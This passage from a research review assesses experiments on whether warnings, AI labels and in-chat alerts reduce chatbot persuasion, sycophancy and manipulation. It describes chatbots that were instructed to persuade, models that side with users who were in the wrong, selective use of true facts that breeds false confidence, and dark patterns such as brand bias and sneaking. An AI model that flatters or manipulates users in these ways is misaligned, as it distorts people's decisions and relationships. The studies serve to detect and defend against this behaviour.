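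The sycophancy training made the chatbot less likely to put a user's wrong item in exactly the same position. The odds fell by about 74% relative to the change in the other group (odds ratio 0.26, 95% confidence interval 0.09 to 0.73). But the chatbot was no less likely to include the item somewhere in its ranking, and people's final rankings were no more accurate.

With 60 people, the trial could easily have missed a modest improvement in accuracy. Some of the fall in copying may also be a return to normal, since on a related measure the chatbot followed the sycophancy group's rankings more closely than the other group's before the training began. Because everyone watched the literacy video, the trial can show only what the extra training added, not whether the video itself helped.

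The tips may have failed because people discussing their own ranking with a chatbot will almost certainly mention the items on it, even if they avoid saying which ranking they prefer. People might prevent more of the copying by asking for the chatbot's ranking before revealing any of their own.

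## Warnings before a chatbot argues about politics

The chatbot in Koyuturk and colleagues' experiment copied people's mistakes without trying to persuade them. But a political campaign or a company can instruct a chatbot to change people's minds. Recent experiments suggest that a short warning about such a motive weakens the chatbot's influence. Unfortunately, it can do so even when the chatbot is right.

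### Why knowing the motive helps

A shopper who knows that a salesperson earns commission will probably discount a compliment on their taste. The shopper is using what Friestad and Wright (1994), in *The Persuasion Knowledge Model*, called persuasion knowledge, which is what people know about the goals and tactics of those who try to persuade them, and about how to cope. Most research has linked this knowledge to scepticism, but *Beyond Skepticism* reports four studies in which drawing on it could make people find a source more credible.

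Telling people about a motive is the simplest way to make them aware of it, and psychologists had already tested this. In *Effects of Forwarning of Persuasive Intent and Involvement on Cognitive Responses*, Petty and Cacioppo (1979) warned some college students that a message was an attempt to persuade them. They thought of more counterarguments and had fewer favourable thoughts than unwarned students, and the message changed their minds less. The warning had a larger effect when the topic affected the students directly.

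A forewarning like this includes the threat from McGuire's treatment but not the rebuttal, so people have to find the counterarguments themselves. Wood and Quinn (2003), in *Forewarned and Forearmed?*, combined 17 comparisons between people who heard a persuasive message with a warning and people who heard it without one. On average, the warning reduced persuasion by d = 0.38 (95% confidence interval 0.28 to 0.48). Warnings that mentioned only the intention to persuade worked about as well (0.45) as those that mentioned only the topic and the position (0.42). People who got both a warning and a message still moved slightly towards the message's position compared with people who got neither (d = 0.21).

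Six of the experiments compared topics that mattered to participants with topics that didn't. For example, a university might plan to introduce a new final exam soon, or only years later. Warnings reduced persuasion by d = 0.92 on the topics that mattered and had almost no effect on the others (0.01). The 0.92 is probably too high, because these groups had only 10 to 22 people each and two of the experiments found effects of more than two standard deviations, which is implausibly large for a warning.

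The effect also seems to depend on having time to think. In three experiments, people did an unrelated task between the warning and the message, and the warning no longer had a clear effect. A chatbot user who reads a warning and then turns to their own problem may be in a similar position. All the warnings in the review came within 15 minutes of the message, so they are poor evidence that a notice shown only at sign-up would work.

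Wood and Quinn found that people who had been warned about a message moved towards its position before hearing it if the topic mattered little to them (d = 0.41), especially when they expected an expert or a very persuasive speaker. Wood and Quinn suggest that agreeing early protects people from feeling gullible later. The shift almost disappeared when researchers cancelled the message. Measuring people's views straight after a warning could therefore mislead researchers about whether the warning will protect them.

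### Fifty-seven words before the conversation

In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) tested a 57-word forewarning about chatbots on 3,208 Americans in two experiments. It explained that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced. It added that, besides making mistakes, they can be prompted to persuade or manipulate people instead of informing them, and may then present evidence selectively to favour one side.

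This is a tactic warning because it mentions one-sided evidence as well as a motive. Reading it takes well under a minute, while playing LLMimic takes about 15 minutes.

In the first experiment, 1,992 people discussed housing policy with OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which used either facts or emotional appeals. Before and after the conversation, they answered four questions, such as whether they wanted denser housing in their neighbourhood. They also chose whether $100 should go to an organisation that campaigns against gentrification or one that campaigns for zoning reform. The researchers averaged all five answers on a scale from 0 to 100.

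In the second experiment, 1,216 people each discussed one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI. The topics included the minimum wage, the death penalty and support for Israel. A third group read the general warning and also learned which way the chatbot would argue, for example that it had instructions to make them agree that the death penalty is right for murder.

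Conversations in both experiments lasted at least three exchanges. The table shows how much less people's attitudes moved in the chatbot's direction when they had read a warning.

| Experiment | Warning | Reduction in attitude change (points out of 100) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Housing, GPT-4.1 | General | 1.81 | 0.74 to 2.89 |
| Fifteen topics, Grok 4.5 | General | 3.23 | −0.04 to 6.51 |
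| Fifteen topics, Grok 4.5 | General, plus the chatbot's position | 3.50 | 0.06 to 6.93 |
| Both experiments pooled | All warnings | 2.06 | 0.73 to 3.40 |

The effect of the general warning in the second experiment narrowly misses statistical significance on its own, but it is in the same direction as the more precise result on housing. Telling people which way the chatbot would argue made no detectable difference. The experiment could easily have missed a difference of two or three points, but the result matches Wood and Quinn's finding that a warning of intent is enough. The result is also convenient for app developers, who often can't know what position a chatbot will take.

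Orchinik and Rand also converted the effects into percentages of the attitude change in the control group. In the pooled estimate, the warnings reduced attitude change by 48.1% (95% confidence interval 36.8% to 59.5%).

Trust in generative AI in general fell by 0.83 points out of 100 more among people who saw a warning than among those who didn't, a difference that could be due to chance. The confidence interval runs from a fall of 2.35 points to a rise of 0.69, so the fall could be as big as the warning's effect on political attitudes. Still, the warning did better than the health cards in Zhou and colleagues' experiment, which clearly lowered trust. Orchinik and Rand take the warning's result as a sign that it protected people from political persuasion without turning them against AI in general.

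That is weaker evidence than a test of discernment would provide. Every chatbot in these experiments had instructions to persuade, so the experiments couldn't show whether warnings would also make people wrongly resist a balanced chatbot. The researchers say future work should check whether warnings also weaken persuasion that benefits people.

The warning also had advantages it would lack in many ordinary conversations. Participants had a political opinion to defend, and the chatbot usually argued against it. People who like what a chatbot says have less reason to argue back, which may help explain why warnings about flattery have so far failed. Some participants may also have guessed that the researchers wanted them to resist, and reported less change in their opinions than they felt.

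### What the 48% measures

The published percentage is hard to interpret. Pooled across topics, people in the control group moved 8.42 points toward the chatbot's position, and the warnings reduced this shift by 2.06 points, or about 24%, which is half the published figure.

Both figures can be correct because they average different things. Suppose a warning reduces attitude change from 4 points to 2 on one topic and from 16 points to 14 on another. The two percentage reductions (50% and 12.5%) average about 31%, but the average reduction of 2 points is 20% of the average change of 10 points without a warning. Orchinik and Rand calculated 32 separate percentages, one for each type of warning on each topic or persuasion strategy, and pooled them. They chose percentages because attitude change in the control group varied widely between topics.

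Pooling percentages may also exaggerate the effect. The second experiment had three groups and 15 topics, which leaves about 27 people in each group on each topic. If the control group's views shift a lot by chance, the warning looks more effective on that topic. Dividing by the larger control change also makes the percentage look more precise, so it gets more weight in the pooled result. The reduction in points doesn't have this problem.

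Regression to the mean also makes the percentages too low. People who give a high or low answer once tend to give a less extreme one the next time, even if nothing has happened in between. The chatbot argued for more agreement if a participant's starting answer was below 40, and for less if it was above 60. The researchers chose the direction at random only for answers between 40 and 60. Because the chatbot was nearly always arguing towards the middle, regression to the mean counted as persuasion.

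Suppose answers have the same average (50) and spread in both surveys, and correlate at 0.9 between them. People who first answer 80 will then average 77 (50 + 0.9 × 30) without talking to anyone. If 3 of the control group's 8.42 points came from this drift, the chatbot's real effect would be 5.42 points, and a reduction of 2.06 would be 38% of it. The problem is probably worse in the second experiment, which measured change on the same question that determined the chatbot's position, than in the housing experiment, which used only one of its five measures to determine it.

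The comparison between people with and without a warning is still fair, since both groups should drift by the same amount. There is therefore good evidence that the warning reduced attitude change, but it is uncertain how much of the chatbot's influence it removed. An estimate of between a quarter and a half seems reasonable. Someone who starts at 70 and would have ended at about 62 without a warning ends at about 64 with one.

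Participants reported their attitudes only immediately after the conversation, so it is unclear whether the 2-point difference would last a month, or whether the warning would help people resist a different chatbot a week later. Inoculation lessons often fade within days if people don't practise, so it would be safer to show the warning at the start of each political conversation than only once at sign-up.

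### When the chatbot is right

A warning that makes people argue back can also stop them from learning something true. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) tested this with 2,144 Americans in December 2025 and January 2026. Each participant held at least one of six views that most academic economists reject, including the beliefs that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing, that tax cuts pay for themselves, and that each job an immigrant takes is one fewer for a US citizen.

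Participants had a three-round conversation about one of these views with GPT-4.1, which had instructions to persuade them of the economists' position without making up evidence. Before it started, the researchers randomly assigned them to one of four groups:

- no message;
- an even-handed notice that AI systems can be biased despite their designers' efforts, and are better treated as helpful tools than as the final word on contested issues;
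- a warning that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party the participant opposed;
- the same warning, plus facts about the political donations and statements of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and a photo of Altman with either Donald Trump or the Democrat Nancy Pelosi.

Without a message, people's agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. It fell by 0.93 points after the shorter partisan warning and 0.86 after the longer one. The shorter warning therefore made the drop 23% smaller (95% confidence interval 9% to 35%), and the longer one made it 28% smaller (16% to 40%). Regression to the mean affects these percentages too, because people had to agree at least moderately with a misconception to qualify for the study.

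Of every 100 people who held a misconception, about 34 completely abandoned it after a conversation without a warning, compared with about 22 when the longer partisan warning came first.

Republicans read that ChatGPT leaned left, and Democrats read that it leaned right. The researchers used only true statements about Altman, but the model can't lean against both parties overall. The warning worked on both groups, and any difference in its effect between them could be due to chance. People seem to have responded to the suggestion that the chatbot was on the other side rather than to any flaw in its evidence.

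Conversation transcripts support the idea that a warning prompts counterargument. People who had read the longer warning wrote more and argued more, but weren't noticeably more dismissive. Petty and Cacioppo found the same response in 1979 in students reacting to a fixed message. A chatbot can reply to each objection, but in this experiment arguing back still left people less persuaded.

The warning also slightly reduced people's trust in AI chatbots in general (d = −0.10) and their willingness to use AI again to challenge their opinions (d = −0.20). The trust result differs from Orchinik and Rand's, but both trust effects are small enough that the two experiments don't really conflict.

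Some of the six views aren't purely factual. For example, whether the federal government should cut spending when it is short of money, as a household would, depends partly on what people want from government, so resisting the chatbot on that topic isn't necessarily an error. Resisting it on whether tax cuts pay for themselves would be harder to defend.

The even-handed notice had no detectable effect. The estimated reduction in persuasion was about 2%, and the data are compatible with anything up to about 17%. Orchinik and Rand's general warning didn't mention a party either, but it worked. One likely reason is that it described someone deliberately using the model to persuade or manipulate, whereas the even-handed notice described a flaw that designers were trying to fix. Persuasion knowledge theory would predict this, since only the general warning gives people a motive to recognise. But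 the experiments also differed in their topics and measures, so testing this explanation would require comparing the two messages within one experiment.

Together, the results suggest that a warning about motives makes people harder to persuade in general. If such a warning weakened honest and dishonest arguments equally, it would help only where chatbots mislead people more than they inform them. That might be true of a chatbot run by a political campaign, but a warning on every political conversation with an ordinary assistant could easily do more harm than good. It would be better to warn people only when a chatbot has instructions to take a side. Researchers could test this by giving the same warning before conversations with a misleading chatbot and an accurate one.

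### Labels that name only the author

Several proposed laws would require a simpler notice, a label on AI-generated text or images. The EU's AI Act already includes such a requirement. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a label makes political messages less persuasive.

Gallegos and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans a message in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They chose policies that people rarely discuss, so that participants would be open to changing their minds. They used GPT-4o to write all the messages and corrected any factual errors by hand. Some participants read that the message came from an expert AI model, some read that it came from a human policy expert, and the rest saw no label.

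The messages raised support for the policies by an average of 9.74 points out of 100. Messages with an AI label were 0.11 points more persuasive than unlabeled messages (95% confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96) and 1.04 points less persuasive than messages with a human label. Both differences could be due to chance. Labels didn't clearly change how accurate people thought the messages were or whether they intended to share them.

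The experiment rules out a large effect, since even the most favourable end of the interval is a reduction of 1.73 points, or about 18% of the total. It doesn't prove that labels are weaker than warnings about motives, because the difference between the label's 0.11-point reduction in attitude change and the 2.06-point reduction from Orchinik and Rand's warnings is only borderline statistically significant. The studies also used different topics, and one tested single messages while the other tested conversations.

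Two features of the design may have hidden an effect. The label described the AI as an expert, which could have offset any distrust. And 31% of people who saw no label thought AI had written the message. When Gallegos and colleagues left out people who didn't believe their label, the AI label reduced persuasion by 1.82 points compared with the human one, just short of statistical significance. But leaving people out after they have seen the label can make the groups differ in other ways. The data are from 2024, and attitudes to AI may have changed since.

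Other studies have found that people do discount AI. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Ballot and colleagues in which 554 people discussed COVID-19 conspiracy theories with a language model. Their belief in the theories fell further when they thought they were talking to a human. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), another review, cites an experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when they thought AI had written them. But people's judgments of how persuasive an argument is don't always match how much it changes their minds, which is why Gallegos and colleagues measured attitudes before and after.

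Across a wider range of studies, whether a message comes from an AI or a human seems to matter little. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* cites a meta-analysis by Huang and Wang of 121 experiments with 53,977 people. AI and human communicators were about equally effective at changing attitudes and behaviour, but AI was less effective at changing what people intended to do.

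Labels work better on images. In two experiments in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, labeling AI-generated images lowered belief in their implied claims by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations. A picture of a flooded street is evidence of a flood only if someone photographed the street, so learning that AI made the picture removes the evidence. But learning that AI wrote an argument for paying student athletes doesn't change how good the argument is.

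Even when a label reduces belief, it may not help readers tell true claims from false ones. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* reports that people doubted headlines with an AI label even when the headlines were true or written by humans. A label doesn't indicate whether the text is accurate or whether someone is using it to influence readers. Chatbot users already know they are talking to an AI, but they may not know that someone has instructed it to argue for a particular side.

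## Warnings about flattering chatbots

The chatbots in the political experiments mostly argued against what people already believed, so a warning gave people one more reason to keep their own view. A sycophantic chatbot takes the user's side, so people who heed a warning about it have to doubt something they are glad to hear. So far, such warnings have lowered people's opinion of the chatbot without clearly making them less sure of themselves.

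### Flattery in a quarrel

The clearest evidence of harm comes from research on personal conflicts. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 language models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. Other Reddit users had judged every poster to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases on average.

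The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the US. In the first two, participants imagined being the person in the wrong in a dispute like these and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. Some got a sycophantic chatbot, which approved of users' actions about as often as leading commercial models do, and the others got one that disapproved.

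Afterwards, participants rated, from 1 to 7, how far they had been in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising. The table shows how approval changed these ratings compared with disapproval.

| Experiment | Participants | Sense of being right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, varying the reply's tone | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 |
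| Imagined dispute, varying the reply's supposed author | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 |

Assuming 400 people in each group, the published confidence intervals for the live chat imply effect sizes of about d = 0.63 for the sense of being right and d = 0.26 for willingness to repair. In letters to the other person in the dispute, 75% of participants apologised or admitted fault after disapproval, compared with 50% after approval.

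These figures don't measure the effect of flattery against getting no advice. None of the experiments had a group without a chatbot, or one with a neutral chatbot, because Cheng and colleagues found that people often took neutral replies as approval. Some of the difference could therefore come from the benefit of hearing criticism. In the live chat, nobody can say who was in the right, so feeling less in the right wasn't necessarily an improvement for every participant.

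### Agreeable advice that still informs

A second experiment did include a comparison without a chatbot, and its results were much more reassuring. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,510 US adults 10 decisions each from a set of 30, such as how to invest some money, how much tax someone owes and how much of $3 to give to a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then made some decisions straight away and others after talking to a chatbot for about three minutes. The chatbot was either an ordinary one or one instructed to help them feel confident about their leaning.

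Even the ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Yet after talking to it, people who had leaned in opposite directions made choices that were 0.22 standard deviations closer together. In the giving task, this would mean that people who had planned to give a lot gave a bit less, or that people who had planned to give little gave a bit more. Of the 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82.3% had predicted that the chatbot would push people further apart.

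The more sycophantic chatbot brought people's choices together less than the ordinary one did, leaving them about as far apart as with no chatbot. This is probably because the ordinary chatbot agreed with people but also gave them useful information they had overlooked. On tasks with a correct answer, the ordinary chatbot improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations.

The two studies don't really contradict each other. One compared flattery with criticism and the other with silence, and they covered different subjects. A chatbot that agrees with someone's investment plan can still mention a risk they hadn't thought of. In a quarrel, the most important thing the user may have overlooked is the other person's point of view, and Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic replies were less likely to mention it.

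A warning that made people ignore every agreeable chatbot could therefore deprive them of good advice about money while protecting them in quarrels. But knowing about flattery may have little effect either way. Participants who named flattery or sycophancy as a downside of AI tools and those who didn't showed no noticeable difference in how they responded to the chatbots. The first group hadn't read a warning right beforehand, so this is only indirect evidence of a warning's effect.

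### Three banners above a chat

Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, tested warnings directly. They reused the live-chat design with 2,610 people, who each discussed a real conflict for eight turns. Everyone talked to a sycophantic chatbot, a version of GPT-4o with instructions to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified. The researchers randomly assigned people to one of four groups of about 650:

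- no banner;
- a basic banner saying that the chatbot was AI, not human;
- a sycophancy banner saying that the chatbot was AI and "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong";
- an impact banner, which added that this has been shown to harm people's relationships and well-being.

The basic banner is a disclosure label like those lawmakers have proposed for chatbots, and the other two are tactic warnings. The banner stayed above the chat throughout, so forgetting can't explain a weak result. But neither tactic warning included a rebuttal, such as a way to tell deserved agreement from flattery, so the experiment tested only the forewarning part of McGuire's treatment.

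The basic banner had no detectable effect on any measure. The other two lowered people's opinion of the chatbot. In the table, moral trust means belief in the chatbot's integrity, and performance trust means belief in its ability. The second column shows how much sycophancy changed each measure in Cheng and colleagues' live chat, calculated from their confidence intervals in the same way as before. A warning that fully cancelled that effect would change each measure by the same amount in the opposite direction.

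| Measure | Effect of sycophancy in the earlier live chat (d) | Effect of the sycophancy banner (d) | Effect of the impact banner (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral trust | 0.27 | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Performance trust | 0.31 | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Likelihood of using the chatbot again | 0.31 | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Sense of being right | 0.63 | −0.08 (could be chance) | −0.09 (could be chance) |
| Willingness to repair | −0.26 | 0.06 (could be chance) | −0.01 (could be chance) |

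The banners' effects on trust and influence differ less than the significance tests suggest. The fall of 0.11 in performance trust was statistically significant and the fall of 0.09 in the sense of being right was not, but the two are almost the same size. The contrast is clearer when the falls are compared with the increases sycophancy produced in the earlier experiment. The banners offset roughly 60% to 70% of the increase in moral trust, but only about 13% to 14% of the increase in the sense of being right. These percentages are rough because they combine two experiments with different participants.

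Before collecting data, Ibrahim and colleagues chose d = 0.15 as the smallest effect worth caring about. They would conclude that a banner had no meaningful benefit only if its 95% confidence interval excluded a benefit that large. The table applies this rule to the two tactic warnings. A benefit is any change towards feeling less in the right or more willing to repair.

| Banner and outcome | Estimated benefit (d) | Largest benefit within the interval | Rules out a benefit of 0.15? |
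|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy banner, sense of being right | 0.08 | 0.19 | No |
| Impact banner, sense of being right | 0.09 | 0.20 | No |
| Sycophancy banner, willingness to repair | 0.06 | 0.17 | No |
| Impact banner, willingness to repair | −0.01 | 0.09 | Yes |

Three of the four results are therefore inconclusive by the researchers' own standard. The banners didn't reliably reduce the chatbot's influence, but the paper's title claims more than these results support. If we treat the two tactic warnings as one, their effect on the sense of being right is about d = −0.085, with an interval from roughly −0.18 to 0.01, so a small benefit is more likely than none.

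Such a benefit would be small for the sense of being right. Even the most favourable end of the interval, 0.20, is only about a third of the 0.63 that flattery added in the earlier experiment. Willingness to repair is harder to judge because flattery affected it less. A warning that cancelled half of that effect would score only about 0.13, below the threshold. The sycophancy banner's interval is wide enough that the banner could have cancelled about two-thirds of the effect.

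The experiment also had no group that talked to an honest chatbot. Some people in a dispute have done nothing wrong, and a good adviser would tell them so. If a warning banner made these people doubt themselves as much as it did everyone else, it would be making users more suspicious without helping them tell flattery from sound advice. A better test would show the same banner above both a flattering chatbot and an honest one, using disputes in which outsiders agree on who was at fault.

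### Trusting a chatbot less without resisting it more

Other studies have found the same gap between how people rate a chatbot and how far it sways them. In Cheng and colleagues' second experiment, everyone read replies written by AI, but some people thought a human had written them. Those people rated the writer higher on every measure than the others did, including by about 1.1 points on moral trust. But believing the writer was human made no clear difference to how right they felt or how willing they were to make amends.

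Warnings may also have little effect outside quarrels. Ibrahim and colleagues cite research by Marvel and Ju in which warning labels didn't reduce the overconfidence that sycophantic chatbots produced in political discussions.

Ratings can also change a lot when influence doesn't. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, had 200 people discuss three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard, with one of four versions of the same model. One version had instructions to put accuracy ahead of agreement, one had no special instructions, and two were sycophantic to different degrees.

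In a separate test where a simulated user kept pushing for wrong answers, the accurate version was right 81.9% of the time, the ordinary one 59.6% and the most sycophantic one 8.7%. But participants found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, and trusted it less than the ordinary one. There was no clear difference between versions in how often participants changed their opinions, though those who used the accurate version were more likely to become less confident than those who used the ordinary one. With only about 50 people per version, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect on opinions.

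The political warnings seem to have had the opposite result. They reduced attitude change without clearly lowering trust. Orchinik and Rand had expected warnings to help partly because earlier studies found that people who distrust AI are less persuaded by it. The banner results suggest that lowering trust doesn't by itself produce much resistance, so the distrustful people in those studies may have differed in other ways, such as being more inclined to argue.

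The two results aren't exact opposites, because Orchinik and Rand asked about trust in generative AI in general, while the banner experiment asked about one chatbot. A more important difference is probably whose side the chatbot took. Someone whom the chatbot supports after a quarrel would have to think of objections to their own behaviour.

### Does flattery work through feeling understood?

One explanation from Ibrahim and colleagues is that a warning changes people's considered opinion of a chatbot, while flattery works through their feelings. A person who feels understood and cared for might be swayed even by a chatbot they don't fully trust. They cite 2010 research by Chan and Sengupta, which found that flattery can affect people's behaviour even when they recognise it as insincere.

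The banners didn't reduce how understood, validated or cared for people felt (all effects were d = 0.07 or smaller). The explanation predicts this, but the result would be the same if those feelings had nothing to do with the chatbot's influence.

Two other findings count against it. In their first experiment, Cheng and colleagues gave people the same advice in either a warm, human-like style or a neutral, machine-like one. The style made no clear difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to repair the relationship. PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* describes experiments by Rathje and colleagues on political topics. The one-sided choice of facts made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while validation made the conversations more enjoyable.

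Feeling understood may therefore do more to explain why people like sycophantic chatbots than why they are swayed by them. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) also supports this interpretation. In its five studies of 3,075 people, participants chose sycophantic AI because it was easy to talk to and made them feel understood, not because they thought its advice was better.

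Findings about political discussions may not apply to quarrels, though. Researchers can separate a chatbot's facts from its compliments in a political discussion, but telling someone in a quarrel that they acted reasonably is both a compliment and advice. The experiment on style varied only how warmly the chatbot wrote, so it doesn't rule out that people were responding to the approval.

### Does the warning seem to be about other people?

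Ibrahim and colleagues suggest another explanation, the third-person effect. People often accept that a bias affects others but doubt that it affects them. Consistent with this, one participant in Zhou and colleagues' health experiment said they worried about AI's risks more for other people than for themselves.

Participants in the banner experiment didn't rate how likely they were to fall for flattery, so the experiment didn't test the explanation. Their trust in the chatbot they were using fell, so they did apply the warning to it. But they could believe that it flattered its users and still think it had judged their own case fairly. To test this, researchers could ask people how much the chatbot had swayed them and how much it would sway someone else, then check whether those who said it had swayed them little were any better at resisting it.

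The researchers also suggest, less convincingly, that a warning may give people a false sense of understanding how the chatbot works, which could make them rely on it more. They cite two papers for this, but in one of them, Puppart and Aru's trial with Estonian students, the students who had the lesson relied on ChatGPT less. Greater reliance on a flattering chatbot should also have made people feel more in the right, but those who saw the tactic warnings felt, if anything, slightly less so.

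### Does the praise seem earned?

Someone who thinks they behaved well has no reason to see agreement as flattery, because they would expect a fair judge to agree too. Rathje and colleagues, whose participants saw sycophantic chatbots as unbiased, call this failure to notice sycophancy "blindness". *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, the 2025 preprint of Cheng and colleagues' study, includes a similar result. When participants wrote about their experience, 7% of those with a sycophantic chatbot described it as objective or unbiased, compared with 8% of those whose chatbot had disapproved. *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026) cites research by Noshin and colleagues in which users were unlikely to notice sycophancy as it happened.

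People notice some flattery. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), participants read about conflicts and saw AI replies with different amounts of validation. They could recognise excessive validation, and they trusted it less. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one, even though nobody had told them how the two differed. A warning may add little when the flattery is that obvious. Warnings are needed most for the milder agreement of ordinary chatbots, which is harder to tell from a sincere opinion.

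People who see a chatbot as more objective do seem to be swayed more by it. In Cheng and colleagues' second experiment, the adviser's approval had a larger effect on how right people felt and how willing they were to make amends when they thought the adviser was more objective. If this perception caused the difference, a warning that greatly reduced it should help, and the banners may have failed because they lowered it by only d = 0.11. But people may also call a reply objective because it convinced them.

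The earned-praise explanation has the most support of the three, and it shows why the sycophancy banner is hard to act on. The banner says that the chatbot may agree with people even when they are wrong. Readers who are sure they are right can believe this and still conclude that it doesn't apply this time.

### When discounting flattery isn't enough

A warned user may also be swayed for the sensible reason that flattering advice can still contain information. Suppose 30 of 100 business plans are good, and a chatbot praises all 30 and 20 of the 70 bad ones. Users who take praise at face value will go ahead with all 50 praised plans, believing each is good.

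Suppose a warning tells users exactly how often the chatbot praises bad plans. They will work out that a praised plan has a 60% chance of being good (30 out of 50). If they go ahead with any plan more likely to succeed than fail, they will still choose the same 50 plans, including the 20 bad ones. The warning has cut their confidence in praised plans from 100% to 60% without changing their decisions. Ignoring the chatbot wouldn't help either, because a plan picked at random has only a 30% chance of being good, so they would drop all 100 and lose the 30 good ones.

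In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) used a mathematical model and simulations to study a more elaborate version of this problem. Their simulated user updates its beliefs perfectly in response to evidence, but a sycophantic chatbot can still make it very confident of something false over a long conversation. United Nations University's *The Echo Chamber in Your Pocket* explains that this happened even when the chatbot stated only true facts, because it picked the ones that supported what the user already believed. Telling the simulated user about the sycophancy reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it.

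This can't be the whole explanation for the banner results. The chatbot in that experiment had instructions to approve of everyone, so its approval contained no information, and users who knew about the instructions should have ignored it. But the banner said only that the chatbot "may" agree with people who are wrong. Users couldn't tell whether this happened once in a hundred conversations or every time, and a more exact warning might have worked better.

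Judging by the model, a warning can tell users that a chatbot selects its arguments, but not which arguments it has omitted. Users in a quarrel could find some of the omitted arguments by asking the chatbot to describe the dispute as the other person would. They could also describe it themselves as if they were the other person, then compare the reply with the one they got to their own account. If the chatbot sides with each person in turn, its approval is weak evidence that the user is right.

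None of the banners suggested anything like this. In the closest test, a small trial by Koyuturk and colleagues, tips such as asking the chatbot for criticism didn't clearly improve people's decisions. But the decisions were survival puzzles, in which people had no pride at stake. Asking for the other side also wouldn't work well with a chatbot instructed to approve of whatever the user did, because it might describe the other person's view only to dismiss it.

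## Alerts that name manipulation during a conversation

A second system can read the conversation and alert the user when a manipulative move occurs, naming the move. Users then don't have to remember a lesson or watch for tactics while they think about their own problem. The alert is also harder to discount than a general warning because it points to a particular reply in the user's own chat. Someone who reads that a chatbot "may" flatter people can believe it and still think the praise they received was fair.

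### A watchdog beside the chat

Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026), in *AI Watchdog*, tested a prototype with an animated dog that sits next to the chat window. The dog barks when a detector finds one of five "dark patterns", which are ways of steering users against their interests:

- sycophancy, such as empty praise;
- brand bias, where the chatbot describes one product more warmly than another;
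- anthropomorphization, where it claims human feelings or memories;
- sneaking, where it slips in a topic the user never raised;
- harmful generation, such as encouraging people to ignore a risk to their health or privacy.

The detector is Llama-3.3-70B, a language model that anyone can download. After each reply, it compares the latest exchange with written definitions of the five patterns. If it finds a match, the dog barks, and a box names the suspected pattern and prompts the user to reconsider the reply, but doesn't indicate whether the advice is good.

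In the experiment, 150 US adults planned a trip to Paris and researched a work presentation with GPT-4o. The researchers instructed the chatbot to use each pattern once per task, at fixed points, and participants then chose whether to follow its suggestion. For example, it praised the more expensive and lower-rated of two hotels.

The researchers randomly assigned 30 people to each of five groups. Two groups got a briefing on the five patterns before the chat, and one of them also practised writing a manipulative message. Two other groups got alerts during the chat, which one group could dismiss and the other had to answer in writing before continuing. Everyone could click a flag icon on any message that seemed manipulative.

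| Help | Manipulative messages flagged | Manipulative suggestions followed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.7% | 71.7% |
| Briefing | 10.0% | 60.0% |
| Briefing and writing exercise | 10.7% | 59.3% |
| Alerts that users could dismiss | 4.3% | 53.7% |
| Alerts that users had to answer | 0.7% | 63.0% |

None of the help clearly improved participants' ability to recognize manipulation. Four in five participants flagged no manipulative messages, and the differences between groups could be due to chance. Flagging is also a poor measure for people who got alerts, since they had little reason to flag a message the alert had already pointed out. But they didn't report noticing more manipulation afterwards either.

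People with dismissable alerts followed manipulative suggestions less often than people without help, by 18 percentage points. This was the only statistically significant improvement. The hotel choice is the best evidence that their decisions got better, because one hotel was worse on both price and ratings. Half of the control group chose it, compared with 13% of people with dismissable alerts. Other suggestions are harder to judge, because a suggestion that comes with a compliment can still be a good one.

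Participants left 54 of the 300 final choices unanswered, and the researchers counted these as resistance. If people with dismissable alerts skipped more choices than the control group did, part of the 18-point drop comes from counting skipped choices this way.

### Was immediate help better than advance help?

The experiment doesn't show that immediate help works better. People with dismissable alerts followed manipulative suggestions 6 percentage points less often than people who got only the briefing, but the 95% confidence interval for that difference, calculated from the published averages, runs from about −4 to 17. With the two versions of each kind of help combined, people followed 59.7% of the suggestions after advance help and 58.4% with immediate help.

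Briefing people in advance probably worked too. Together, the two briefed groups followed suggestions about 12 percentage points less often than the control group (95% confidence interval roughly 4 to 20). The researchers didn't plan this comparison, and neither briefing had a significant effect on its own. With 30 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only effects of about d = 0.7 or more.

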